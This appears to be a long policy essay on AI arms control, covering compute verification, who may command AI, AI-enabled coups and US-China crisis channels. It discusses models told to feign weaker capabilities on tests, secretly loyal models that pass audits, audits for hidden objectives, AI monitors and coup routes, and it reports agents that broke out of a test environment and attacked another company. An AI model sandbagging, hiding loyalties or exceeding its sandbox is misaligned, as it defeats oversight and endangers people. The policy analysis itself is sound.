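A treaty could also limit what developers train on their chips without limiting the number of chips. At regular points in a training run, the developer would record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights. An inspector would pick a stretch of the run, repeat it on a small set of chips that both governments trusted, and compare the results with the recorded fingerprints. Power meters and devices attached to the cables would help show whether the data centre had done any undeclared work.

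*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to collect such evidence. Besides the meters and cable devices, it lists security features inside the chips, protected whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary spying. It outlines a plausible answer to every technical problem it identifies. But many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been seriously tested, and a determined state could probably get round them until research is much further along.

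The interviews and whistleblower schemes could start sooner, but they depend on people who may be loyal to their government or afraid of it. The chip features avoid that problem but require trust in whoever made the chips. China would have little reason to believe a compliance report from a chip that an American company had designed.

Secrets may be easier to protect than they were with missiles. The legal publication Lawfare describes methods of computing on private data that let an inspector confirm a result without seeing the data. A developer could, in principle, prove that a run stayed under the ceiling without revealing its code or weights. Secrecy matters more with aligned AI than with warheads, because an inspector who copied the weights would have the weapon itself.

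Checks on training runs would still miss a good deal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that a developer could split a large run among several providers, much as people split bank transfers to stay below the amount banks must report. A permitted run also becomes a forbidden one if it continues long enough.

Better training methods would make a ceiling on training compute less restrictive while diplomats were still negotiating it. The talks that produced the first American-Soviet limits on long-range missiles lasted about two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972. If the compute needed to train an equally capable model fell by two-thirds each year, a ceiling proposed on the first day of such talks would be about sixteen times too high by the signing.

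### What a random check can find

Inspectors can detect cheating by examining a small random sample of chips. Suppose a country declares a million chips and uses 2 per cent of them for forbidden work. Inspectors who examine 200 chips at random would catch at least one misused chip about 98 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.982). The result would hardly change if the country had declared ten million chips and misused the same percentage.

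The same sample is much less likely to detect a smaller violation. If the country misuses 0.2 per cent of its chips, which is still 2,000 of them, a check of 200 chips finds a misused one only about a third of the time. Inspectors would need to check about 1,950 chips to get back to a 98 per cent chance of detection.

Having to travel also makes random checks harder. Inspectors must choose which buildings to visit, and a forbidden training run would probably occupy whole buildings. If all the misused chips are in 2 of the country's 100 data centres and inspectors visit 10 at random, they have only a 19 per cent chance of visiting at least one of those two. They would also need a trustworthy log of past work, because the operator could return the chips to permitted jobs before the inspectors arrived.

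No sample of declared chips, however large, can reveal undeclared ones. A country that kept 20,000 chips in an unlisted warehouse would pass every check on the million it had declared. The IAEA had the same problem in Iraq, which hid its weapons work from inspectors who were watching its declared sites.

### Counting agents and capabilities

A government afraid of Amodei's ten million automated weapons researchers might prefer to limit the number of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. Treaties counted deployed warheads, so negotiators might try to count deployed agents. Inspectors could estimate the number from the chips in use and logs of the agents' work. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a narrower version, in which inspectors would monitor only the compute each country devotes to military AI, much as they track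 nuclear material.

AI agents have no fixed job. An operator could switch a million of them from accounting to weapons design within minutes, whereas a stored warhead has to be moved to a missile before use. A limit on military compute would therefore leave out most of the compute that a country could use for war.

Limits on capabilities would address the danger most directly. One example from Baker and colleagues is a rule requiring developers to test how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction, and to reduce that risk before releasing the model widely. Fujimoto and Benz see a basic obstacle to using such tests in a treaty. Nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts from any country can confirm, but nobody has a comparable way to establish beforehand what harm an AI system could do. Researchers can partly trace how a model reaches its answers,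 but not well enough to settle a dispute between rival governments.

Alignment makes limits on AI capabilities even harder to verify, because whoever controls an obedient model could tell it to fail the test and convincingly imitate a weaker one. Inspectors would need to control the test and examine the model's weights, and they would still have to confirm that the model they tested was the one the army used.

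A model could also gain a forbidden skill after passing. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) tries to prevent this by limiting further training of an existing model to 10²³ calculations. At the speed used in the table, 1,000 chips could do that many in about three days.

### What alignment does to the motive for a limit

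Alignment would weaken rivals' motive for a treaty or a joint project, because they would no longer share a fear of losing control of AI. The limits they could still negotiate would mostly help one side and hurt the other.

Unequal starting points then become the main difficulty. Ferguson quotes Anthropic's May 2026 estimate that, with tighter export controls, the United States would have about eleven times as much compute as China's AI industry. An equal cap at China's level would require the United States to give up ten-elevenths of its compute while China gave up none. If both cut by half, the United States would still have eleven times as much. China objects to nuclear limits for much the same reason, since a freeze would leave it with about an eighth of the American or Russian total.

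A treaty could still benefit both sides if it protected something they both need, as the 1972 limit on missile defences protected the ability to retaliate. Two rivals with aligned AI might similarly ban the equipment that a disarming strike would require, such as thousands of interceptors in orbit or fleets of underwater drones that follow submarines. Inspectors could count satellites as they once counted missiles, though counting the drones would be much harder. The ban would not address the danger from better software for analysing images or breaking into command networks, because inspectors could not count software.

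### The case for AI détente

Ferguson wants Washington and Beijing to ease their rivalry through an agreement on AI arms control, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the 1970s. He compares the present American lead to the nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 and thinks that Xi could reasonably fear a cyberattack before China catches up. He argues that China's most obvious response would be to take control of the Taiwan Strait, and with it TSMC's chip factories, and that China might only have to claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwan's imports and dare the Americans to object.

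The Soviet Union waited until it had reached nuclear parity before negotiating, but Ferguson argues that China needs to negotiate now because it is behind in AI and therefore vulnerable. He also wants the United States to restrain itself, and proposes that the two countries work together to keep models as capable as Claude Mythos Preview from spreading.

China's nuclear policy fits his argument poorly. China is far behind in warheads too, and it has responded by refusing limits and building more. A weaker country may well fear attack, but it may also fear that a treaty will keep it weak.

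His argument also gives the United States a motive, though a less reliable one. Most of the American advantage in compute comes from factories in Taiwan, so the United States could lose the source of its lead if it pushed China too far. This would motivate American officials only if they believed that the danger was serious and that limits on AI would reduce it. Ferguson doubts that the present administration believes this, since its stated policy is global AI dominance.

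Governments are not currently attempting a treaty, and the incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September sets no limits on either side. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, considers a treaty "very, very unlikely" in the foreseeable future, though he thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to talk.

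### Calls to pace development

Other proposals would limit the speed of progress instead of the amount of AI. In September 2026 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which sets out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on how fast to advance, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026).

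This resembles graduated reciprocation, a Cold War method in which one side makes a voluntary concession and invites the other to match it. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) recommends the method for AI and says the European Union might go first because it is less focused on military advantage. The method suits small steps that a company or country can reverse if nobody follows. Fujimoto and Benz likewise suspect it may be too early for binding limits on military AI, and suggest starting with openness about military research.

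Agreeing to slow AI development could benefit two nuclear rivals even if AI were already aligned. Researchers would no longer need the extra time to make AI safe, which is the best-known reason for pacing, but both rivals could use it to fix weaknesses in their arsenals before the other side's software found them. They wouldn't have to agree on final limits on size.

However, it would be hard to say what pace the parties had agreed to. Suppose governments let the largest training run double in size each year. If methods also improved threefold a year, the effective compute behind the best model would grow sixfold. If everyone kept to the rule, it would also preserve any lead that one side had at the start, and in May Anthropic had urged the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

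Panda and McKeon ask how anyone would know whether domestic companies and foreign competitors were honouring an agreement to slow down. At present governments know little about their own companies. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no American federal law specifically requires AI developers to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and that the main federal testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year. The Chinese government has broader powers but divides supervision among several agencies. Neither government could give the other much assurance about laboratories it doesn't monitor.

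### Where a limit could hold

Two evenly matched rivals could probably verify that each was keeping to a high limit on AI training in large data centres, provided inspectors were there continuously and each government first learned to supervise its own companies. Panda and McKeon think politics has been a bigger obstacle to nuclear verification than technology, and expect the same with AI. Better monitoring equipment, such as power meters, will not lead a government that believes it is winning to accept a limit.

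If only one country led in AI, it and its rivals would have little reason to sign the same treaty, because the leader would want to keep its lead and the rivals would want to end it. If many countries had capable models, the dangerous work could be done in buildings too small to find, so a treaty could cover only the largest training runs.

A limit might appear to work for years after inspections have stopped. New START's inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, three years before the treaty expired. With AI, the equivalent warning would be a growing gap between the number of chips factories had made and the number inspectors could find.

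## Who may order use: custody, command and decisions made by machines

Arms-control treaties limited how many warheads a state could have, but left each government to decide who could order their use. Governments controlled this through laws on ownership, locks on the weapons and rules about who had to take part in a launch. Aligned AI also needs rules about who may give it orders. Those rules would have to cover far more kinds of order, because AI can do the work of the officers and officials who used to carry orders out.

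### How governments kept the bomb in few hands

The quarrel in Congress over atomic energy ended in August 1946 with the Atomic Energy Act, which created a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The Act gave the government ownership of the country's fissile material and the plants that made it in quantity, barred patents on atomic weapons, and made facts about their design secret as soon as anyone discovered them. Companies still did much of the work under government contracts, with Union Carbide running uranium plants in Tennessee and General Electric making plutonium in Washington State. Congress let companies build their own power reactors in 1954 and own the fuel in 1964, but never let them own the weapons.

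President Truman kept nuclear bombs in civilian hands, and in 1948 he turned down a request from the armed forces to take custody of them. The forces gained custody of most of the weapons during the 1950s and moved many to bases in allied countries, where a local army or a single officer might have seized one. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, called permissive action links, for the weapons kept in Europe. A locked warhead will not arm without the right code, and later versions of the lock disable the warhead after too many wrong guesses.

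Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or able to launch one alone. In an American missile bunker, two officers must turn their keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A second crew in another bunker must normally do the same before a missile can launch.

All these measures restrain people below the president, who can order a nuclear attack without anyone's agreement. The officers who receive the order check that it came from the president but have no duty to judge whether it is wise. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training to command missiles, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from training and later discharged him.

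Stronger locks also make a weapon more likely to fail when a government wants to use it. For decades American missile submarine crews could launch without a code from outside, and British crews still can, because an attack might kill whoever held the code.

### Company heads and the power to release

No American law gives the government ownership of advanced AI, and the companies that train the models decide when to release them. Anthropic limited its Mythos model to a small group of partners, including banks and large technology companies, and added another 150 organisations in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). That month President Trump signed an order asking developers to voluntarily give the government access to advanced models a month before release. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*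 (2026). Ten days after he signed it, the government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models, showing that it can intervene after a release.

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) compares the heads of these companies to a president with sole authority over nuclear weapons. In both cases, one person makes a decision that could harm millions of people, although the harm from AI comes later, when somebody misuses the model. She points out that many Americans are uneasy about even presidents having sole authority. Members of Congress have proposed that nobody should be able to order the first use of nuclear weapons alone, and some other nuclear states already require more than one person to decide.

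In her view, the comparison fails because company heads lack the checks that apply to a president. Voters choose the president, Congress can impeach him, the Twenty-fifth Amendment allows his removal from power, and officers can refuse an order that breaks the laws of war. Company heads have no democratic mandate and answer to investors.

The checks on the president are weaker than this contrast suggests, and Gibbons acknowledges doubts about how well they work. Missiles can leave their silos within minutes, but impeachment takes weeks, and the Twenty-fifth Amendment requires the vice-president and most of the cabinet to agree. An officer can refuse a launch order in time, but Hering's career shows how little the Air Force encouraged refusal.

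Company heads face some restraint. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, but he returned within five days after staff and investors revolted. This supports Gibbons's point about who actually holds a company head to account. Amodei says AI companies need more separation of power than ordinary firms, and cites Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission. OpenAI's experience suggests such a body may struggle to overrule a leader whom staff and investors support.

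Gibbons's comparison fits the danger from a company's customers better than the danger from the company itself, because releasing a model is closer to selling a weapon than to firing one. With aligned AI, the equivalent of a launch order is an instruction to the most capable system. A company head who never released that system could have more power than one who sold access to everybody.

Her War on the Rocks article also uses the Pentagon's term "surety", which means keeping weapons safe, secure and under positive control. She thinks surety will be much harder for AI because the companies earn money by distributing their models quickly and widely. It is less difficult than she implies as long as the company hosts the model itself and keeps the weights secret.

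### What the White House accord requires

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company promised four layers of control:

- monitoring of its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers and for unintended hacking;
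- an internal team to check that the monitoring works;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator to check it again;
- an independent committee of the board to receive the reports and see that somebody fixes any problems.

In December the companies agreed to set up the internal team and hire the auditor by the end of the month. They would aim to convene the board committees and adopt minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

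Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the agreement creates no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method, so the companies could set quite different standards. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) adds that the accord has no formal means of enforcement, though Trump called it "morally binding". Federal officials are not relying on the accord alone. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies, and a new task force is considering whether existing liability laws apply to them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) says the task force is due to report within 120 days of its creation on 4 October.

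According to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the controls should ensure that each company's technology "behaves as intended". Aligned AI would pass that test by definition, even if the head of the company intended to rig an election with it. The board committee might object, but at Meta, for example, Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the shareholder votes that choose the board. None of the four layers limits what a company head or a president may tell an obedient system to do.

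### Whether the state should own it

Ivo Daalder, a former American ambassador to NATO, goes much further in *We Don’t Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* He asks why a technology whose own makers compare it to nuclear weapons should be left to the market. Countries dealt with the bomb through government ownership and international rules, and he thinks they should own and control AI in the same way. He suggests that the European Union buy Anthropic, though he admits this sounds outlandish.

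Much of his alarm comes from models that escaped their tests and attacked real companies. Alignment would prevent such attacks, so that part of his case wouldn't apply. His argument about ownership would still apply, because a few unelected people would command the system.

Private companies build much of the American nuclear arsenal. Lockheed Martin makes the submarine-launched missiles, and contractors run the weapons laboratories and plants. The government owns the warheads and decides whether to use them. Under a similar arrangement for AI, engineers could stay at their companies while the state took over the weights of the most capable models and the largest data centres.

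Buying Anthropic would be a difficult way to begin, because its latest valuation is about four times the European Union's yearly budget. The US government can also block foreign purchases of American companies on national security grounds, and would be unlikely to approve this one after restricting foreigners' use of two of the company's models. An American president could not simply seize the company either. When Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court made him return them because Congress had not authorised the seizure.

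The stronger case against nationalisation is that it would give the best AI to a government that already commands the army and the police. A separate company can refuse the government's demands. Gibbons reports that Anthropic lost a Defense Department contract after refusing to give way on lethal autonomous weapons and surveillance. The department then labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a step that courts have called unlawful. The director of a government laboratory could have raised the same objections, but would have worked for the people giving the order.

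Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, warns in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory) against measures that reduce competition among suppliers or restrict advanced AI to a chosen few. Amodei would let the government block dangerous releases, but only for four listed risks and with protection against political favouritism. Both men work for companies that might lose their independence under Daalder's proposal. Even so, public ownership would put a large share of the economy under the same authority as the police. The 1946 Act did not do this, because hardly anyone was using atomic energy yet.

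### Orders that a machine has to interpret

Nuclear commanders leave as little as possible to interpretation. The president chooses from attack plans that officers prepared in advance, and the crews receive a short coded message telling them which plan to carry out. The bomb itself has to be given only a target and a time to explode, since it doesn't choose aims or run an office.

An aligned agent is useful largely because its controller can leave the details to it. A minister might tell one to run the tax office or find out who is smuggling weapons, and it would make thousands of choices the minister never saw. It would also keep its authority from day to day, as an official does.

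Suppose the minister tells an agent to stop leaks from the ministry, and it searches journalists' phone records to find their sources. If the minister wanted that, the agent faithfully carried out a bad order. If the minister only wanted better passwords, the agent made an error in following a vague order. Either way, the journalists suffer the same harm, and the minister has an incentive to claim afterwards that it was an error.

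An agent's error and a minister's deliberate order need different remedies. Clearer instructions, limits on what the agent may touch and a habit of asking first all help against errors, but they won't stop a minister who wants the phone records, because he will give the agent clear permission to search them. Only somebody with the power to stop the minister, or to punish him later, can help in that case. A record of the instructions would let a court tell the two cases apart.

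Alignment makes errors rarer. Barak thinks the failures of today's models mostly come from misunderstanding a task or pursuing it the wrong way, and seldom from a hidden goal. Gibbons recounts that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face because they could not complete their task from inside the test environment. An aligned system would have realised that nobody at OpenAI wanted this and stopped to ask.

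Asking takes people's time, however. Suppose a government's agents make a million decisions a day, and their instructions don't cover one in every 10,000. The agents would ask 100 questions a day, which two or three officials could handle at ten minutes each. If the agents asked about one decision in every hundred, the government would need more than 200 officials. A government in a hurry, or one that feared a faster rival, would be tempted to tell its agents to ask less often.

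### Rulers who need nobody's consent

Rulers with nuclear weapons still depended on their own officials. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, employed about 91,000 people to watch the population, or about one for every 180 citizens, and had even more informers. With obedient AI, a government could read the messages and write the reports with a small fraction of that staff. Barak imagines AI tax agents that a government could use against its opponents and that would never leak, blow the whistle or resign.

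Soldiers have stopped rulers before by refusing orders. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow needed elite troops to storm the Russian parliament building, but the troops held back and the coup collapsed within three days. In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Some commanders did not carry out orders to drag legislators out, and the legislators voted within hours to end martial law.

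An unlawful order is more likely to succeed when fewer people are needed to carry it out. Suppose it needs 20 people, each of whom independently has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that all 20 obey is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI does most of the work and the ruler needs only two people, each as likely to refuse as before, the chance that both obey is 0.9², or 81 per cent, which is almost seven times as high.

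The result for 20 people depends heavily on the assumptions, because a ruler might fill every post with loyalists and can also replace anyone who refuses. In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned, but the next official in line carried out the order. The resignations still damaged Nixon because the public heard about them.

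| Whose cooperation the ruler needs | Chance that the order succeeds |
|---|---|
| 20 people who decide independently | 12% |
| The same 20, if it takes two refusals to stop the order | 39% |
| 20 people, with an even chance that all are loyalists who never refuse and that each has a 20% chance of refusing | 51% |
| Two people who decide independently | 81% |
| 20 copies of one AI model that has a 10% chance of refusing | 90% |

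The average chance of refusal is 10 per cent in every row. Twenty people protect the public much less when their decisions are linked, just as 200 warheads protect a country less when they are all on one submarine. Links between people can also help, because soldiers who see one comrade refuse may follow him. Copies of a model don't offer this protection, since nearly all of them would respond to the order in the same way. The 81 per cent figure for two people is probably too low, because a ruler who needs only two can pick the most loyal.

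### Coups with obedient AI

The fullest account of this danger is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought. They argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in an established democracy, and they describe three ways AI would make that easier.

In one scenario, a head of state or military commander replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. He no longer has to win anyone over, because the people who might have refused have lost their jobs. This could happen gradually and for ordinary reasons, such as saving money.

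The danger may also start inside an AI company. Its leaders could secretly make a model loyal to themselves. The model could then pass every test, be used throughout the government and armed forces, and obey those leaders when they called on it. If it helped to train later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them. Such a system is aligned in the sense used here, but its customers are wrong about who controls it.

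The last route depends on exclusive access to AI with superhuman skill at strategy, persuasion, cyberattack or weapons design. A few people in a company or government might have such access and could use it to gain power step by step, perhaps legally at first.

Davidson and his co-authors want AI developers to write and enforce rules against using their systems for a coup, to audit models for secret loyalties, and to share their best systems with several independent groups. They also want governments to set principles for their own use of AI, oversee the leading projects more closely, and buy the systems they depend on most from more than one supplier.

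Some evidence suggests that audits can find a model's hidden purpose. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic trained a model to pursue an odd objective and challenged four teams to discover it. Three teams succeeded. The fourth, which could question the model but had no access to its weights or training data, failed. Auditors would therefore need full access, and plotters at the top of a company could refuse it or show them a different model.

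One objection to this account is that a coup still needs physical force. Somebody has to occupy buildings and arrest people, and robots that could do this do not yet exist in large numbers. Building them would take thousands of workers and a visible budget, which would give opponents time to react. This is a good reason to doubt a sudden coup by a company, but it applies less to a president, who already has an army and may only need AI to replace the officials who would argue with him.

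Alignment would remove one of the better reasons for a plotter to hesitate before relying on AI for a coup, which is the danger of losing control to the AI. Those who object that the plotter would probably lose control may be right about today's systems.

The safeguards also carry risks, because giving more people access to the best systems creates more chances for theft and for attacks by small groups. Barak describes a general conflict between controlling AI and distributing it, and doubts that either extreme would turn out well. A reasonable compromise would give the legislature, the courts and a few independent auditors the same systems as the executive, without publishing the weights.

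### Which nuclear controls carry over

A rule requiring several people to approve an order would work for aligned AI if it applied only to a short list of acts, such as using force inside the country or searching the private messages of large numbers of citizens. Two officers can take part in every missile launch because launches almost never happen, but nobody could approve every instruction that a government gives its AI. Retraining the model is the most important act to include, since anyone who can retrain it can remove the other rules.

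A ruler might evade the list by splitting a forbidden job into harmless-looking pieces. One copy of the AI could identify the government's critics, another look up their addresses, and a third plan routes for police vans. A nuclear launch can't be hidden this way. Because an AI's work can be, the approval rule depends on someone seeing all the instructions together.

The locks used on nuclear weapons carry over less well to AI. A stolen warhead is still locked, but a thief who copies a model's weights can run them on other chips and train away any restriction. A requirement that chips get regular electronic permission to run would be harder to evade, but the official who issued the permissions could switch off much of the economy by withholding them, so that power would also need a two-person rule.

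Auditing could work better for AI than it did for weapons. A computer system can record every instruction, and another AI can read all the records. Barak argues that overseers could show an AI monitor more secrets than they would show any person, because they can erase its memory afterwards. Officials also could not hide misconduct from it in a large volume of documents. But a monitor obeys whoever controls it, so if the president controlled it, it would report the president's crimes to the president. Courts and legislatures would need their own monitors. Amodei similarly proposes that anyone facing legal or regulatory action should have access to AI as capable as the government's.

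These controls matter most when one country leads in AI alone, because a person who took over that country would face no equally powerful country abroad. Two rivals would each be tempted to drop slow approvals for fear that the other already had. If many actors had capable AI, a country's courts, newspapers and opposition could use it to watch the government, but more people would also have the means to attempt a coup.

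AI that refuses unlawful orders has no nuclear precedent. No warhead could check whether an order was legal, and the armed forces trained their crews not to hesitate. Amodei proposes court-supervised autonomous weapons and suggests training them to seek out that oversight. Weapons trained this way would be close to AI that refuses unlawful orders. He would also ban the use of fully autonomous weapons inside the country.

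Barak thinks relying on the model's character would be a mistake. He doesn't want an "AI Snowden" that leaks secrets on moral grounds, and considers it undemocratic for companies to design one. Unlike soldiers, who can go home and read the news, a model working on classified material also has too little information about the outside world to determine whether it is helping with a seizure of power.

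His objections are strongest against a system that decides for itself what is right. They are weaker against a fixed rule, such as one requiring the system to wait for a judge's approval before it helps detain a legislator. The system could follow that rule without understanding the political situation, and the legislature could write it instead of the company. The rule would still fail if the ruler had already replaced the judges.

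It would also fail if the government could get a version of the model without the rule. Barak expects considerable pressure to use models that refuse less in classified work, where users want predictable systems. Some requests for such models would be reasonable, since an army can't rely on air defences that might refuse to fire. A request to remove the rule about judges would be a much clearer warning sign, though the public might never hear of it if the contract was secret.

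## Crisis channels and the norm against use

Rules on who may give orders work inside one government, but a foreign government that finds AI agents in its networks can't see those rules and has to guess whether anybody ordered the intrusion. Washington and Moscow had to make similar guesses during the Cold War, and they set up channels for explaining alarming events without first agreeing how many weapons either could have. They also refrained from using nuclear weapons although no treaty between them forbade it, which some scholars attribute to a moral norm.

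### What Washington and Moscow had to tell each other

During the Cuban missile crisis, American staff needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct link, known as the hotline. It used teleprinters instead of telephones, which gave each side time to translate and think. Each government had to keep its end working and deliver incoming messages promptly to its leader, but neither had to send any.

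The hotline proved useful in the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967. When Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the Liberty, President Johnson told Moscow that the aircraft leaving his carriers were going to investigate. Soviet ships were following the American fleet and could see where the aircraft went.

The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents went further by listing events that a government had to report:

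- an accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war;
- unidentified objects on its missile-warning systems, or interference with those systems, if either could create a risk of war;
- any planned missile launch beyond its own territory in the other's direction, which it had to announce beforehand.

A government whose weapon was involved in an accident also had to try to make it harmless or destroy it.

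The 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea dealt with warships and aircraft that harassed one another. Captains had to signal their intentions in an agreed code, warn nearby ships when submarines were exercising, and avoid aiming guns or missile launchers at the other side's ships. The governments gave three to five days' notice of dangerous activities on the high seas and exchanged information about collisions. Naval officers met privately every year to review complaints. Serious incidents fell from more than a hundred a year in the late 1960s to about forty a year in the early 1980s, when US-Soviet relations were bad.

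These arrangements worked because both governments feared a war by mistake, usually knew what their own forces had done, and could often check part of what the other told them. Two nuclear-armed rivals with aligned AI would still fear one, but each would find it harder to know what its own forces had done and to check what the other said.

### Explaining what an AI agent did

Suppose engineers in China find AI agents from an American data centre inside a power grid's control system. The US government might have ordered the intrusion, or the agents might have gone further than an official intended. A company might also have sent them, or a thief might be running a stolen copy of an American model. The Chinese government would want to know which, because a company's misconduct calls for prosecution, while an attack ordered by the US government might call for retaliation. Christopher LaRoche,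 quoted in The Straits Times, thinks it is unclear how either government could assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

Today an American official could excuse an intrusion by pointing out that AI agents sometimes attack targets nobody chose, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. That excuse would not work if the agents were aligned, because an intrusion would then probably mean that someone controlling them wanted it.

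Suppose that of 100 intrusions, 80 are accidents and 20 are deliberate, and that the government responsible always claims an accident. The claim is true 80 per cent of the time. Now suppose alignment prevents 99 per cent of the accidents but none of the deliberate intrusions. About 21 intrusions would remain, and the claim would be true in only 4 per cent of them. Alignment would therefore greatly reduce the number of crises but make each one harder to calm. The figures are invented, but the result holds whenever alignment prevents accidents and does not prevent deliberate attacks.

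Some innocent explanations would still be possible, because an aligned agent can act on a vague order or on false information. A government could also truthfully blame a company, but only if it knew what its companies were doing. Even then, Beijing might doubt that Washington had so little control over them.

The duty in the 1971 agreement to make a stray weapon harmless would apply well to AI agents. A government could shut the agents down and tell the victim which systems they had entered, and the victim could confirm that the intrusion had stopped. This would help even if the victim didn't believe the government's explanation.

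Records of the agents' instructions would be weaker evidence, because a controller could tell an obedient system to write false ones. The two governments could make forgery harder by exchanging a digital fingerprint of their records every day. After an incident, the accused government would reveal the relevant entry, and the other could check that it matched the earlier fingerprint. A forger would have to write the false entry before sending the fingerprint. Even so, a government planning an attack could use a system that kept no records.

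The rules for ships would be harder to copy. Governments could require AI agents to identify themselves when challenged, as captains signalled to one another. But an agent sent to spy has to stay hidden, while a warship is already in plain view. Identification would work for agents that governments are willing to acknowledge, such as those taking part in a cyber exercise. Advance notice of large exercises would be useful for the same reason that notice of missile tests was.

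A crisis channel would help two evenly matched rivals most. A sole leader in AI would also need one, because a weaker nuclear state that found the leader's AI agents in its warning system might fear a first strike and launch its own weapons. If many actors had capable AI, states would mainly use the channel to tell a rival that somebody else was responsible for an incident. This would be true more often than if only one or two states had capable AI, but it would be hard to prove.

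### The channel that Washington and Beijing announced

Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to the Chinese foreign ministry (The Standard, *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*). On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in New York. *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (Sedensky, 2026) describes it as a way to flag incidents that threaten national security. The proposal did not cover chip export controls, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

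Both governments announced an incident channel and a dialogue at the end of Xi's visit to Washington that week. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are nearly identical but differ in terminology and timing. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese government called it "AI" and put the exchange "in November 2026". Yeni Şafak's *China, US agree on tariff cuts for $30B in goods* paraphrases the White House as also saying that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" for "applicable technologies". Trump prefers that term for AI in general, so the difference is probably about branding. Still, one side could later claim that an incident involved only ordinary AI and didn't need reporting.

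The quoted passages don't define an incident, whereas the 1971 agreement listed what each side had to report. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times, wondered whether the term would cover a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, who lead the dialogue, are economic officials. They are suited to negotiating a list of reportable incidents, but officers who can stop an operation would be more useful in an emergency.

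It is not clear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent said on 10 November that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, whose purposes included preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, in Taiwan's United Daily News, gave the date of the next exchange as 27 November. In December, The Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, relaying the South China Morning Post, described the status of both the dialogue and the channel as unclear. Bessent and He did not appear to have held a follow-up meeting at the Shenzhen summit. The summit ended on 19 November, so a meeting could still have taken place on the 27th, but none has been publicly confirmed.

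Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that the two countries should agree on what counts as an AI accident and which incidents each must report. That would be a sensible next step, because otherwise a government can keep quiet about an incident without breaking any promise.

A channel also fails if nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The AI dialogue grew out of trade talks, so a quarrel over tariffs or chips could interrupt it. Operators of the Cold War hotline sent test messages every hour, and regular tests of an AI channel would show early whether both sides still took it seriously.

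### How the norm against nuclear use formed

The political scientist Nina Tannenwald gives the best-known account of the norm in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007). She uses "taboo" to mean a widely shared belief that using nuclear weapons is wrong, which makes leaders reluctant to consider them even when they might be militarily useful.

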